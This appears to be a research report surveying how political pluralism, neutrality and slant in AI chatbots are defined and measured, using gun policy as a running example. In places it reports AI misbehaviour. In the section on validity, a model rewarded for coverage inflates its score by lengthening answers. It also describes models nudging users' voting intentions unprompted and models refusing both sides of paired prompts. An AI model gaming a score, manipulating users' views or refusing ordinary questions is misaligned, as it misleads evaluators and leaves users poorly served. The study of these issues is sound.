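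A second example shows how the two measures can differ. On whether the government should limit carbon emissions, the votes divided people into a group of 49 who wanted strict rules, a group of 8 who wanted none, and a group of 3 who wanted regulation balanced against economic cost. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that o4-mini argued for strict rules, and only the 49 felt represented. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach, and only the 3 felt represented. Each model took one position instead of laying out several. Both have a coverage of 0.33, but o4-mini's weighted coverage is 0.82 and Maverick's is 0.05.

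### Scores of the 2025 models

The eight models were all current in early 2025. The table gives their scores after an adjustment for how hard each question was.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 everyday questions | All 60, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
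| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

The mean score is 0.39, and the weighted mean is 0.48. A response that satisfied exactly one group on each question would score 0.169 on average, so the models do considerably better. Their scores are close together, and only Gemma's unweighted score over all 60 questions differs from the average by more than chance would explain.

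The ranking also changes with the subject. DeepSeek V3 is best on everyday questions and worst on political ones. o4-mini, which readers in the Model Slant study considered one of the more slanted models, leads on political questions and comes second to last on everyday ones. A single pluralism score would hide these differences. The political questions are harder for every model, partly because they have 9.6 viewpoints on average, compared with 7.1 for the rest, so each satisfied group adds less to the score.

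The weighted scores are also easy to raise, which makes them look worse. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would earn 0.524, and DeepSeek V3 is the only model that scores higher, by a small margin. A developer could therefore beat the other seven models by training a model to find the majority opinion and argue for it, which would defeat the purpose. The weighted score is a useful check on the unweighted one, but a poor target by itself.

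Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated the eight models' pooled coverage, counting a viewpoint as covered if any model satisfied its holders. The result was 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were not covered by any model. The pooled figure also shows that the models often satisfied different groups, so a combined answer might cover more viewpoints than any single one. It might still fall short of 0.687, because a person who gives a 5 to an answer that argues their case at length might give a 3 to one that makes the same case in one paragraph out of six.

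The maximum of 1 may be unattainable. The participants rated ordinary responses, and none of them saw an answer written to satisfy all six groups on guns, so nobody knows whether such an answer could get a 4 from everyone. Some people may think an answer represents their perspective if it mentions their view fairly, and others only if it agrees with them. The carbon example suggests that agreement raises ratings a lot. If so, part of the gap between 0.39 and 1 reflects how people use the scale, and a better answer wouldn't close that part.

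The threshold of 4 matters for the same reason. The team repeated the analysis with thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9 and found the same top three models over all 60 questions, although the order of the others changed (Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was typically 0.64 for the unweighted scores). These checks support the comparison between models, but they don't help establish the level of the scores, because a lower threshold can only raise them and the team tried no higher one.

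### Predicting the ratings with a model

Recruiting a thousand people for each new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and the participant's ratings of seven responses, and had it predict the rating of the eighth. They did this only for the 15 political questions.

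The judge's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Predicting the average of the participant's seven other ratings gives an error of 0.70, so the judge improves fairly little on the participant's own scores. It also needs those scores as input, so a new question would need a new group of people to write, rate and vote before the judge could be used.

The results look better for whole models. The team replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's predictions, recalculated the scores and compared the new ranking with the human one. The rank correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 means the same order. The main error was with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.226 with human ratings, second to last on the political questions, but 0.329 with the judge's predictions, higher than any other model.

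The figure of 0.88 needs care because seven of the eight models kept their human ratings in each comparison. That is a fair test for placing one new model among models that people have already rated. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues also recommend the judge for choosing among many versions of a model during training, where every score would be a prediction. Ranking all eight models by the judge's published scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, or 0.68 without Claude. The judge correctly identified three of the four best models, so it may still work as a rough filter before a study with people.

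The team used the judge to score three more models, released later in 2025. On the political questions, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.348, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models. The judge's errors on the original eight were as large as 0.10, so the difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is too small to be meaningful. Gemini 3 Pro trails both by more than 0.10, so that gap is more likely to be real.

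None of this describes the models that people used at the end of 2026. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. When instructed to present several perspectives, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 overall and 0.376 on the political questions. The study used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and an adjusted version of the benchmark, so these scores don't show that GPT-5.4 does better than the models of 2025. It is safer to compare GPT-5.4 with a Llama model in the same study, which has only 3 billion parameters and scored 0.394 with the same kind of instruction. Either greater ability does little to improve coverage, or this scoring method doesn't detect the difference.

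### An audit that found high pluralism

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based non-profit, reached a much more favourable verdict in *An AI-Powered Audit*. It put contentious political, social and economic questions to ChatGPT4, Claude, Falcon 7b, Gemini and Llama in English, Colombian Spanish and Serbian. It concluded that several of the leading models show "high levels of pluralism as a default" and are generally effective at conveying competing perspectives, ideologies and values. Scores didn't differ significantly between languages. They were lowest on the role of the state, especially its use of force and its part in the economy, and higher on gender.

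The two studies used different models and questions, which may account for some of the contrast, but they also measured different things. Democracy Reporting International started from a definition of pluralism based on human rights and had language models score the responses against it, with people reviewing the results. Such an evaluator judges whether a response offers a range of views. A response about guns might have one paragraph on preventing deaths, one on the Second Amendment and a closing sentence about common ground. Most outside readers would call this pluralistic, but an OvertonBench participant who opposes new gun laws because they distrust the government might find only one clause close to their view and rate the response 2.

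An outside evaluator also has trouble noticing missing views. Without a record of what people believe, the evaluator can only compare the response with the views that come to mind, and a language model evaluator may well miss the same views as the model it evaluates. There are hints of this in the audit, where the models did less well at balanced representation and cultural sensitivity than at clarity and neutrality, and automated diversity scores sometimes differed from human reviewers' scores.

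How pluralistic a chatbot appears also depends on whether it is compared with individuals or with the public as a whole. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* compared four chatbots with 335 people and found that the chatbots scored significantly higher on what it terms cognitive pluralism. A chatbot can do this and still have a low OvertonScore. Most people argue for their own view when asked about guns, so a chatbot that mentions three views can easily be more pluralistic than a typical person while omitting half of the views the public holds.

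The audit's finding and OvertonBench's can both be right. Many models tend to offer more than one view, but many people still don't recognise their own view in the result. OvertonBench's finding is more informative about whether an answer serves the people who disagree, since it comes from those people.

### What counts as a viewpoint

OvertonBench measures viewpoints rather than framings, because its votes record whether people agree with a statement but not why. People who want gun licensing for health reasons and people who want it for policing would probably both agree with "We need stricter gun laws", so the algorithm would group them together.

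Averaging the ratings can hide the difference again. The largest group on the gun question had about 36 members. Suppose 27 of them think mainly about crime and 9 mainly about suicide, and a model discusses stricter laws only as a way to fight crime. If the 27 rate the answer 5 and the 9 rate it 2, the average is 4.25. The viewpoint counts as covered, although the answer leaves out the main concern of a quarter of the group.

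Framing probably does separate some of the groups. The gun question offers two options, so six viewpoints must differ in more than being for or against. Participants also approved of 49 percent of the statements from outside their own group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this may reflect groups with similar positions and finer differences between them. But nobody has checked whether those differences are in framing. Researchers could check by asking participants which consideration matters most to them and calculating coverage separately for each consideration. Those who count individual arguments instead of viewpoints already do part of this.

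The number of viewpoints is uncertain. The procedure found 19 on whether to fire government workers and 17 on defunding the police, but only 3 on trans rights. Americans' opinions on government employment are unlikely to be six times as varied as their opinions on trans rights. Because the number of viewpoints is the denominator of the score, satisfying one more group adds 0.33 on the trans rights question and about 0.05 on the government workers question.

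Part of the explanation is that many of the groups are tiny. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, which together were held by 6.8 percent of the participants. With about 60 people per question, that is about one person per viewpoint. On universal basic income, o4-mini covered one of six viewpoints, and a single person held it. One person in 60 is weak evidence that "significant swaths" of the population share a view. The opinion may be common and undersampled, or it may reflect one participant's misreading of the statements. Chance can also easily affect the groups when each person votes on only ten statements. If two people each vote on ten statements chosen at random from sixty, they will on average have voted on fewer than two of the same statements.

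The team offers evidence that the groups are genuine. In groups of two or more, members approved of 85 percent of each other's statements and disapproved of 6 percent, but they disapproved of 38 percent of statements from outside the group. The contrast is large, but the algorithm formed the groups from those same votes, so some contrast was bound to appear. A stronger test would form the groups from votes on half of the statements and check them against votes on the other half.

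The procedure also doesn't remove unreasonable views. Any answer that a group of participants shares becomes part of the window, including answers to "What is a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true?", which is one of the 45 everyday questions.

### Whose range it is

All the participants live in the United States. That suits a question about the Second Amendment, but some of the PRISM questions came from other countries, such as one about a friend who hasn't repaid a £100 loan. Americans' views on caring for elderly parents or on when to give children alcohol may differ from those of the people who asked. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call their scores "situated measures, not universal truths" and would like to extend the study to other countries and languages.

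Few others have defined the range of views by the people who hold them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, October 2026) surveyed 70 works on the subject, of which 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and the people who define success. Only four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four treated their population as a whole. The survey found no eligible study that drew a separate Overton window for each country or for each group within a country. One of the four is the work behind PluralEval, which takes its viewpoints from natural crowd discussions, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026).

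On guns, it would be valuable to sample groups separately. A national sample of 60 people contains perhaps a dozen from rural areas, and most of their differences will be lost when they are sorted into one or two groups. If researchers asked 60 rural gun owners, they might find six viewpoints among people who look like a single bloc in the national sample. The same would be true of people who have lost a relative to gun violence.

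### Adding a measure of validity

Coverage also doesn't check whether a response leaves out unreasonable answers, which the definition of Overton pluralism requires. If a model listed the six viewpoints on guns and then added four it had made up, readers would come away believing in four camps that don't exist. Each group could still find its view in the answer, though, and coverage could still be 1.

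The danger arises in practice because training teaches models to produce whatever raises their score. Fu and colleagues rewarded a small model for matching a reference set of perspectives on each question. Without a separate reward for keeping the perspectives distinct, its responses kept getting longer, which they describe as an attempt to inflate coverage. With that reward, the length levelled off. The longer responses didn't match the reference set any better. However, a reward for distinctness only discourages repetition. It doesn't stop a model from inventing views, because an invented view can be distinct from the others.

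Wu and Bodhwani propose to report two numbers together. Let O_H be the set of viewpoints that people support and O_M the set that appears in the response. Then

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|.

Coverage and validity both start from the number of viewpoints that the response and the public have in common. Coverage divides this by the number of viewpoints the public holds, and validity by the number the response presents. (Computer scientists call these measures recall and precision, respectively.) If an answer to the gun question presents four of the six viewpoints that people hold and no others, its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, and its validity is 1. If another answer presents the same four viewpoints plus four that nobody holds, its coverage is still 0.67, but its validity is 0.5. Wu and Bodhwani add that an evaluator must first merge paraphrases, because otherwise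 one position could count several times.

This answers the objection in principle, but in practice somebody has to split a response into viewpoints and match each one with a viewpoint that people hold. OvertonBench avoids that work by asking for a rating of the whole text. Its first author began the project by trying natural language inference software, which tests whether one passage implies another, but she concluded within about two months that it failed on longer texts and on sentences with more than one claim. Language models may do the matching better, but Wu and Bodhwani advise checking their judgments against people's, especially for views that the model is unlikely to know well.

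The validity score is also only as reliable as the survey behind it. Suppose a model mentions that gunshot wounds strain city hospitals, and none of the 60 participants thought of it. The measure would treat the point as invented, although it is a real consideration and the Policy Frames Codebook lists it. A strict validity score could therefore teach models to leave out anything a small sample missed. Researchers could reduce this risk by showing the unmatched views to new participants and counting a view as invented only if nobody recognises it as their own or thinks it reasonable.

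## Aiming for fairness between sides instead of full coverage

Americans probably hold more views on guns than the six identified in OvertonBench, and an answer that gave each a fair paragraph would be long. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that answers covering every reasonable viewpoint tend to be verbose and overload the reader, and may include irrelevant material for the sake of coverage.

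A developer could set the more modest goal of treating the main sides of a dispute equally well. This goal is easier to define and test, and a company facing political pressure over bias can explain it to the public in a sentence. Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias" but has not explained how to define or measure such bias. A company can partly defend itself against accusations of bias by showing that Democrats and Republicans approve of its answers equally. Evidence that an answer covers four of six viewpoints would probably persuade fewer people.

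### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, who also led the survey on twenty political issues, gives the most exact version of this goal in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say that a model's answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the same percentage of each side should approve. He calls this maximum equal approval and likens it to Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. Respondents know that the answer may represent other views, so a gun owner can approve of an answer without agreeing with all of it.

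Suppose a developer has four candidate answers to the gun question and surveys equal numbers of people on each side.

| Answer | Approval among supporters of stricter laws | Approval among supporters of broad gun rights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 80% | 70% | 75% |

A and B each satisfy 65 percent of the people surveyed, so total approval doesn't separate them. If supporters of stricter laws made up 60 percent of the public, A would come out ahead, with 68 percent. But A fails the condition of equal shares by 30 points, so B is the more neutral answer. Equal shares alone would not be enough, because C might be a vague statement that opinions differ, which leaves both sides equally dissatisfied. Only the requirement to maximize approval rules it out.

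D shows a difficulty. Both sides like it better than B, but strict equality would favour B. Stray's instructions for applying the definition suggest a way out: choose the answer with "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously". If *p₁(y)* and *p₂(y)* are the two sides' approval rates for answer *y*, one can read this as choosing the *y* that maximises

min(p₁(y), p₂(y)).

The minimum is 50 for A, 65 for B, 40 for C and 70 for D, so D is chosen. Choosing the highest minimum seems the better rule because it never makes both sides worse off for the sake of equality, though it no longer guarantees equal shares. Small gaps may also be due to chance. With 100 people on each side and true approval of 65 percent on both, the survey would still show a gap of more than 13 points about one time in twenty.

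Stray rejects the simpler rule that a model should never change anyone's mind. In an experiment in early 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues found that conversations with several models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. A developer could train this effect away by penalising any shift in voting intentions, but the resulting model might hide information or lie to stop people from changing their minds. Stray thinks it is legitimate for a model to change people's minds with a better argument, but manipulative to do so by leaving out key facts or perspectives.

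Maximum equal approval allows for persuasion by good arguments, but it doesn't require them to be true. Both sides might approve of an answer that repeats a popular false statistic from each side. Stray presents his definition as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge, and accepts that it won't always give an ideal result.

### Asking readers about slant

A simpler survey asks readers which way an answer leans. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran a large one, summarised in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). In it, 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, giving 180,126 evaluations in total. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and they saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's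 as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

The three researchers also gave the models a short instruction to be neutral. The models then expressed more ambivalence, and readers, especially Republicans, saw less left-leaning slant. Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could use such perceptions to build models that more people trust.

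One advantage of this method is that researchers don't have to decide what an unbiased answer contains. But a slant rating doesn't show whether readers object to an answer's conclusion, its vocabulary or a missing argument. A neutral rating also doesn't mean that people feel fairly represented. Answer C in the table, for example, might score close to zero for slant because it says too little to favour anyone.

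Language models would be doubtful substitutes for human readers here. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content.

### Swapping the sides

A second common test uses paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the side they favour, and compares the model's responses. For example, one might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of gun licensing and the other for a persuasive essay against it. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for the first and a few bullet points for the second, it has treated the sides unequally, even though neither response would look odd by itself.

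Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model graded each pair for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66.

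Claude was grading Claude models as well as competitors' models, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* examines the cases where the two models disagreed. In some of them, Claude marked a pair of answers as uneven because one was more persuasive or better structured, even though both were helpful.

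That standard is hard to apply to domestic politics because the evidence for and against a claim about gun laws may differ in strength, so honest essays for the two sides may not be equally persuasive. A grader then has to decide how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the facts.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing the facts. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country commits a war crime, act of aggression or other violation of international law against another. They then swapped the two countries and kept everything else the same, including the year and the fictional place names. For each scenario, a model had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. Seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered 800 pairs each.

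A Claude model scored each pair from 0 to 3 on five kinds of difference: loaded language, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of argument, the legal standards applied and the assignment of responsibility. The total ranges from 0 (no difference) to 15. Half of the 32 country pairs were in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, either fictional countries or real ones without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

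All seven models were less even-handed with countries in conflict or tension than with the controls. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. For six of the seven models, the largest increase was in loaded language, such as calling the same conduct a "security operation" for one country and an "invasion" for the other. Abboud and colleagues call this framing bias, though it is narrower than framing in Entman's sense.

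The controls were essential. Differences in depth of argument scored highest of the five, averaging 1.18 for countries in conflict or tension. But they also averaged 1.00 for the controls and 0.94 when the researchers reworded only the first sentence of a prompt, so most of the apparent bias was ordinary variation between two long answers. Any test that pairs a request for gun control with a request for gun rights needs a similar baseline.

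Refusals also affected the results. In 22.3 percent of the pairs involving conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, for instance by saying the events were factually wrong. Excluding such pairs improved its score from 4.96 to 3.27. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the best score, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. Refusing both is even-handed but doesn't help the user, and it would do well on a test that measured only equality, as would answer C.

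A second judge, GLM-4.7, ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.93) but gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores. Some of the unevenness may not be favouritism. Because real countries have histories, a model may find a scenario more plausible with one country as the aggressor than with the other. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that using fictional countries doesn't fully separate these explanations.

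### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta ask of their models

Anthropic's published standard is the closest of the three to a list of instructions for contested questions. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. When asked, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise. One of the character traits used in Claude's training lists gun control as a subject on which it should discuss different perspectives without taking sides. Businesses that build products on Claude can set other standards.

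In *An update on our election safeguards*, Anthropic (2026) traces this approach to Claude's constitution, which sets out the company's principles for the model. The approach requires treating different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. The update gives even-handedness scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults that a model should avoid:

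- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering perspectives unequally when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing political questions without a valid reason

The rules behind this policy are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two of them as "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Both are user-level rules, so a user can override them, for example by asking for a one-sided case for gun rights.

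OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than earlier models. Unequal coverage was one of the three most common faults, and the models were least objective when answering strongly charged liberal questions.

Meta has published less detail. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reported that when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Experts told Axios that the effort seemed aimed more at pleasing the political right than at neutrality. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, Meta said that Llama 4 refused debated topics 2 percent of the time, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and that fewer than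 1 percent of its responses showed unequal refusals. These figures are compatible with Llama 4 Maverick's low score on Anthropic's test, because a model can answer both sides but answer one badly.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) mentions "policies to ensure ideological balance" and says the company has turned its guidelines on handling different viewpoints into testable principles. It places Meta's Muse Spark model "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias" but gives no figures and refers readers to a separate safety report. The contents list and scorecards of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) include tests for sycophancy, honesty and scheming, but none for political balance.

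Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for more than two perspectives, but their tests are built mainly around left and right. A model that discussed guns only as a matter of crime could pass Anthropic's paired prompts if it wrote equally well for both sides. OpenAI's grader might penalise the model for unequal coverage, but only if the grader detected the omission.

Comparing different sides can reveal other kinds of unevenness. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that the models were less willing to criticise regimes that restrict speech. A test that only paired Democratic requests with Republican ones would not have revealed this.

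### When coverage and neutrality diverge

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that readers tended to judge models more slanted when they represented more views. They compared OvertonBench with the slant ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, across the seven models and 15 questions the two studies had in common. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41.

Seven models are too few to establish much. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time, was −0.24, meaning that the model with higher coverage was more slanted in 13 of the 21 pairs and less slanted in the other 8. A single model, such as o4-mini, which had high coverage but was slanted, can also change the result considerably.

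Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out minority views, and that an answer presenting several valid perspectives can look biased by comparison. That may be true, but their carbon emissions example fits another explanation at least as well, since o4-mini satisfied the largest group there by taking its side. Perhaps a model that takes a side looks more slanted than one that hedges but satisfies at least one group, while hedging satisfies none. In that case, the correlation between slant and representation is weak evidence about answers that do present several perspectives. Researchers could test this by having the same people rate individual answers for both slant and representation, including some answers written to cover every view.

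Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to use one measure in place of the other, since an answer can seem unslanted and still leave out most people's views.

### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible because every way of answering a political question involves taking some position. The middle of the spectrum is itself a political position, and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks highly. There are also technical obstacles, since training data and human raters have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give some biased answers.

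"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. The first four concern a single answer, the next three a whole system, and the last one all the AI systems in use.

| Approximation | Applied to gun policy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to discuss gun laws | Users get no information |
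| Avoidance | It explains how background checks work but not whether to extend them | Users may be confused, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers are long, and people dispute what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the same answer in Texas and Massachusetts | It ignores what individual users need |
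| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own view | It may reinforce the user's biases |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Users may be swayed despite knowing them |
| Neutrality through diversity | People choose among models with different leanings | Models contradict each other, and some may spread misinformation |

Fisher and colleagues then examined which of the first four approaches models were using in early 2025. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers, while DeepSeek R1 took a side in about 21 percent. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and two people who checked a small sample found 75 percent agreement. The 99.3 percent figure doesn't show that people on either side would have found their own view in the answers, and OpenAI's slightly later GPT-4.1 left most viewpoints uncovered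 on OvertonBench's political questions.

The same test showed a drawback of habitual balance. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of them.

The impossibility argument is strong against a company that calls its model free of bias. It is weaker against maximum equal approval, which only ranks the available answers by how well each side receives them. A developer can prefer answer D to answer A without believing that D is completely neutral. But the ranking depends on a decision about who the sides are, and that decision can't be neutral either.

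### A framing that neither side uses

The choice of sides matters most when the two sides share a framing. An answer that argues both for and against an assault-weapons ban from crime statistics resembles the Gulf War coverage that Entman criticised. It might win 65 percent approval from each side without mentioning suicide. A survey of the two sides would not detect the omission, because neither side was thinking about suicide.

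More measurements on the same left-right axis wouldn't help. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude from their audit that single-axis evaluations are insufficient, partly because models can differ more on cultural questions than one overall score would suggest. The view of guns as a health problem may have no fixed place on that axis. For example, a doctor worried about suicide might support waiting periods but oppose bans, and might have voted for either party.

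Stray's definition doesn't limit the number of sides to two, so a developer could survey a third group, such as people who have lost a relative to suicide with a gun. Suppose only 20 percent of them approve of the answer about crime. A second answer replaces some of the crime statistics with a discussion of safe storage, and 60 percent of each original side and 55 percent of the third group approve of it. The first answer wins by 65 to 60 when only the original two sides are counted, but the second wins by 55 to 20 when the third group is included.

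Adding groups in this way cannot raise the minimum approval for any answer, and will often lower it. With enough groups, the best answer might satisfy only a small part of each group, and the developer would again have to decide which views deserve inclusion. It may be more practical to keep surveying two sides and also check answers against a list such as the Policy Frames Codebook. If both sides approve of an answer that uses only one frame on the list, the developer should find out what the other frames would have added.

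## Letting the user choose the framing

A developer who works from a list of frames, a survey, or a pair of sides has to decide in advance what an answer should include. Advocates of steerable pluralism want the user to decide instead, with the model adopting whatever perspective the user asks for.

Users have often already chosen a framing. A nurse preparing a talk on safe gun storage wants the health frame, and a law student drafting a brief on the Second Amendment wants the constitutional one. Taking either of them through six framings of gun policy would waste their time and might seem condescending. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) point out in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* that voters often ask chatbots to do something for them and rarely ask for an explicit position. Someone who wants help with a letter to the editor, for example, usually knows what the letter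 should argue.

Steering could also help people the default answer serves badly. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that models' opinions on contested questions lean towards those of particular demographic groups. If a model's usual answer about guns reflects the outlook of college-educated city-dwellers, a rural hunter has more to gain than they do from steering it.

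### How strongly the prompt steers the output

Bruinsma and colleagues tested how far six models follow the user's lead before the Swedish election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from three popular websites that match voters with parties, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks, such as a tweet, a speech or a policy brief. Every combination came in a neutral version, a positive one that called the proposition a good idea and a negative one that called it a bad idea. This made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text as only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or a refusal.

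The study calls the three versions "framings", but this report calls them stances. The phrase "a good idea" specifies which side a model should take, but not whether it should argue from cost, safety or national identity. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a text in favour of harsher sentences could emphasise victims, public order, state authority or inequality, but they did not measure such differences.

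The table's second column gives the number of propositions, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts for the neutral prompts were balanced. The third gives the number on which at least half were entirely supportive. The last two columns give the average share of texts that took the requested side.

| Model | Mostly balanced | Mostly one-sided support | Followed "good idea" | Followed "bad idea" |
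|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 90.6% | 98.9% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 22 | 31 | 85.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 82.9% | 97.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 93.2% | 97.0% |

The models' defaults differed greatly. OpenAI's model usually wrote balanced text, while Grok usually argued for the proposition. Adding a few words to the prompt removed most of that difference. Refusals made up only 0.9 percent of all responses.

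No model wrote mainly opposing texts on any neutral proposition. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading this as general political support, since the choice and wording of the propositions may have contributed. Their neutral request about the euro, for example, asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already calls for one side. Some of Grok's 50 supportive majorities may therefore reflect compliance with the request rather than an opinion. The labels also need checking, because the planned comparison with two human coders was not complete.

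When users don't choose a direction, they still get one, and it can depend on which product they use. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged 1.22 on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour), while the other five models averaged −0.03.

The study's design comes from IssueBench (2025), for which Paul Röttger and colleagues derived 3,916 writing templates from real requests to chatbots. In the US version, all the models leaned towards Democratic over Republican positions. In Sweden, all six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but no model was closer to one party than to another by a statistically significant margin.

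Other researchers regard similar flexibility as a fault. *VAL-Bench* (2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts about controversies described on Wikipedia, with each pair designed to draw out opposing stances. A model is consistent if both of its responses express the same stance or both stay neutral. Consistency ranged from about 10 to 80 percent, and only Claude models reached high levels. The researchers worry that an inconsistent model makes people's beliefs depend on how they happened to word a question.

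Each way of scoring suits a different kind of request. Someone who asks for an essay against gun licensing has knowingly chosen a side, but someone who asks "Why do they want to take our guns?" may only want to know what a bill says and probably hasn't thought of the wording as a choice.

Naming an identity seems to steer a model much less than naming a side. Zhao and colleagues tried to make four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answer like 13 groups of Americans defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the unmodified models preferred the target group's answer 29.1 percent of the time. Adding a one-line description of the group raised that rate only to 30.2 percent. Training the models on the group's survey answers with the most effective method tested raised it to 40.6 percent.

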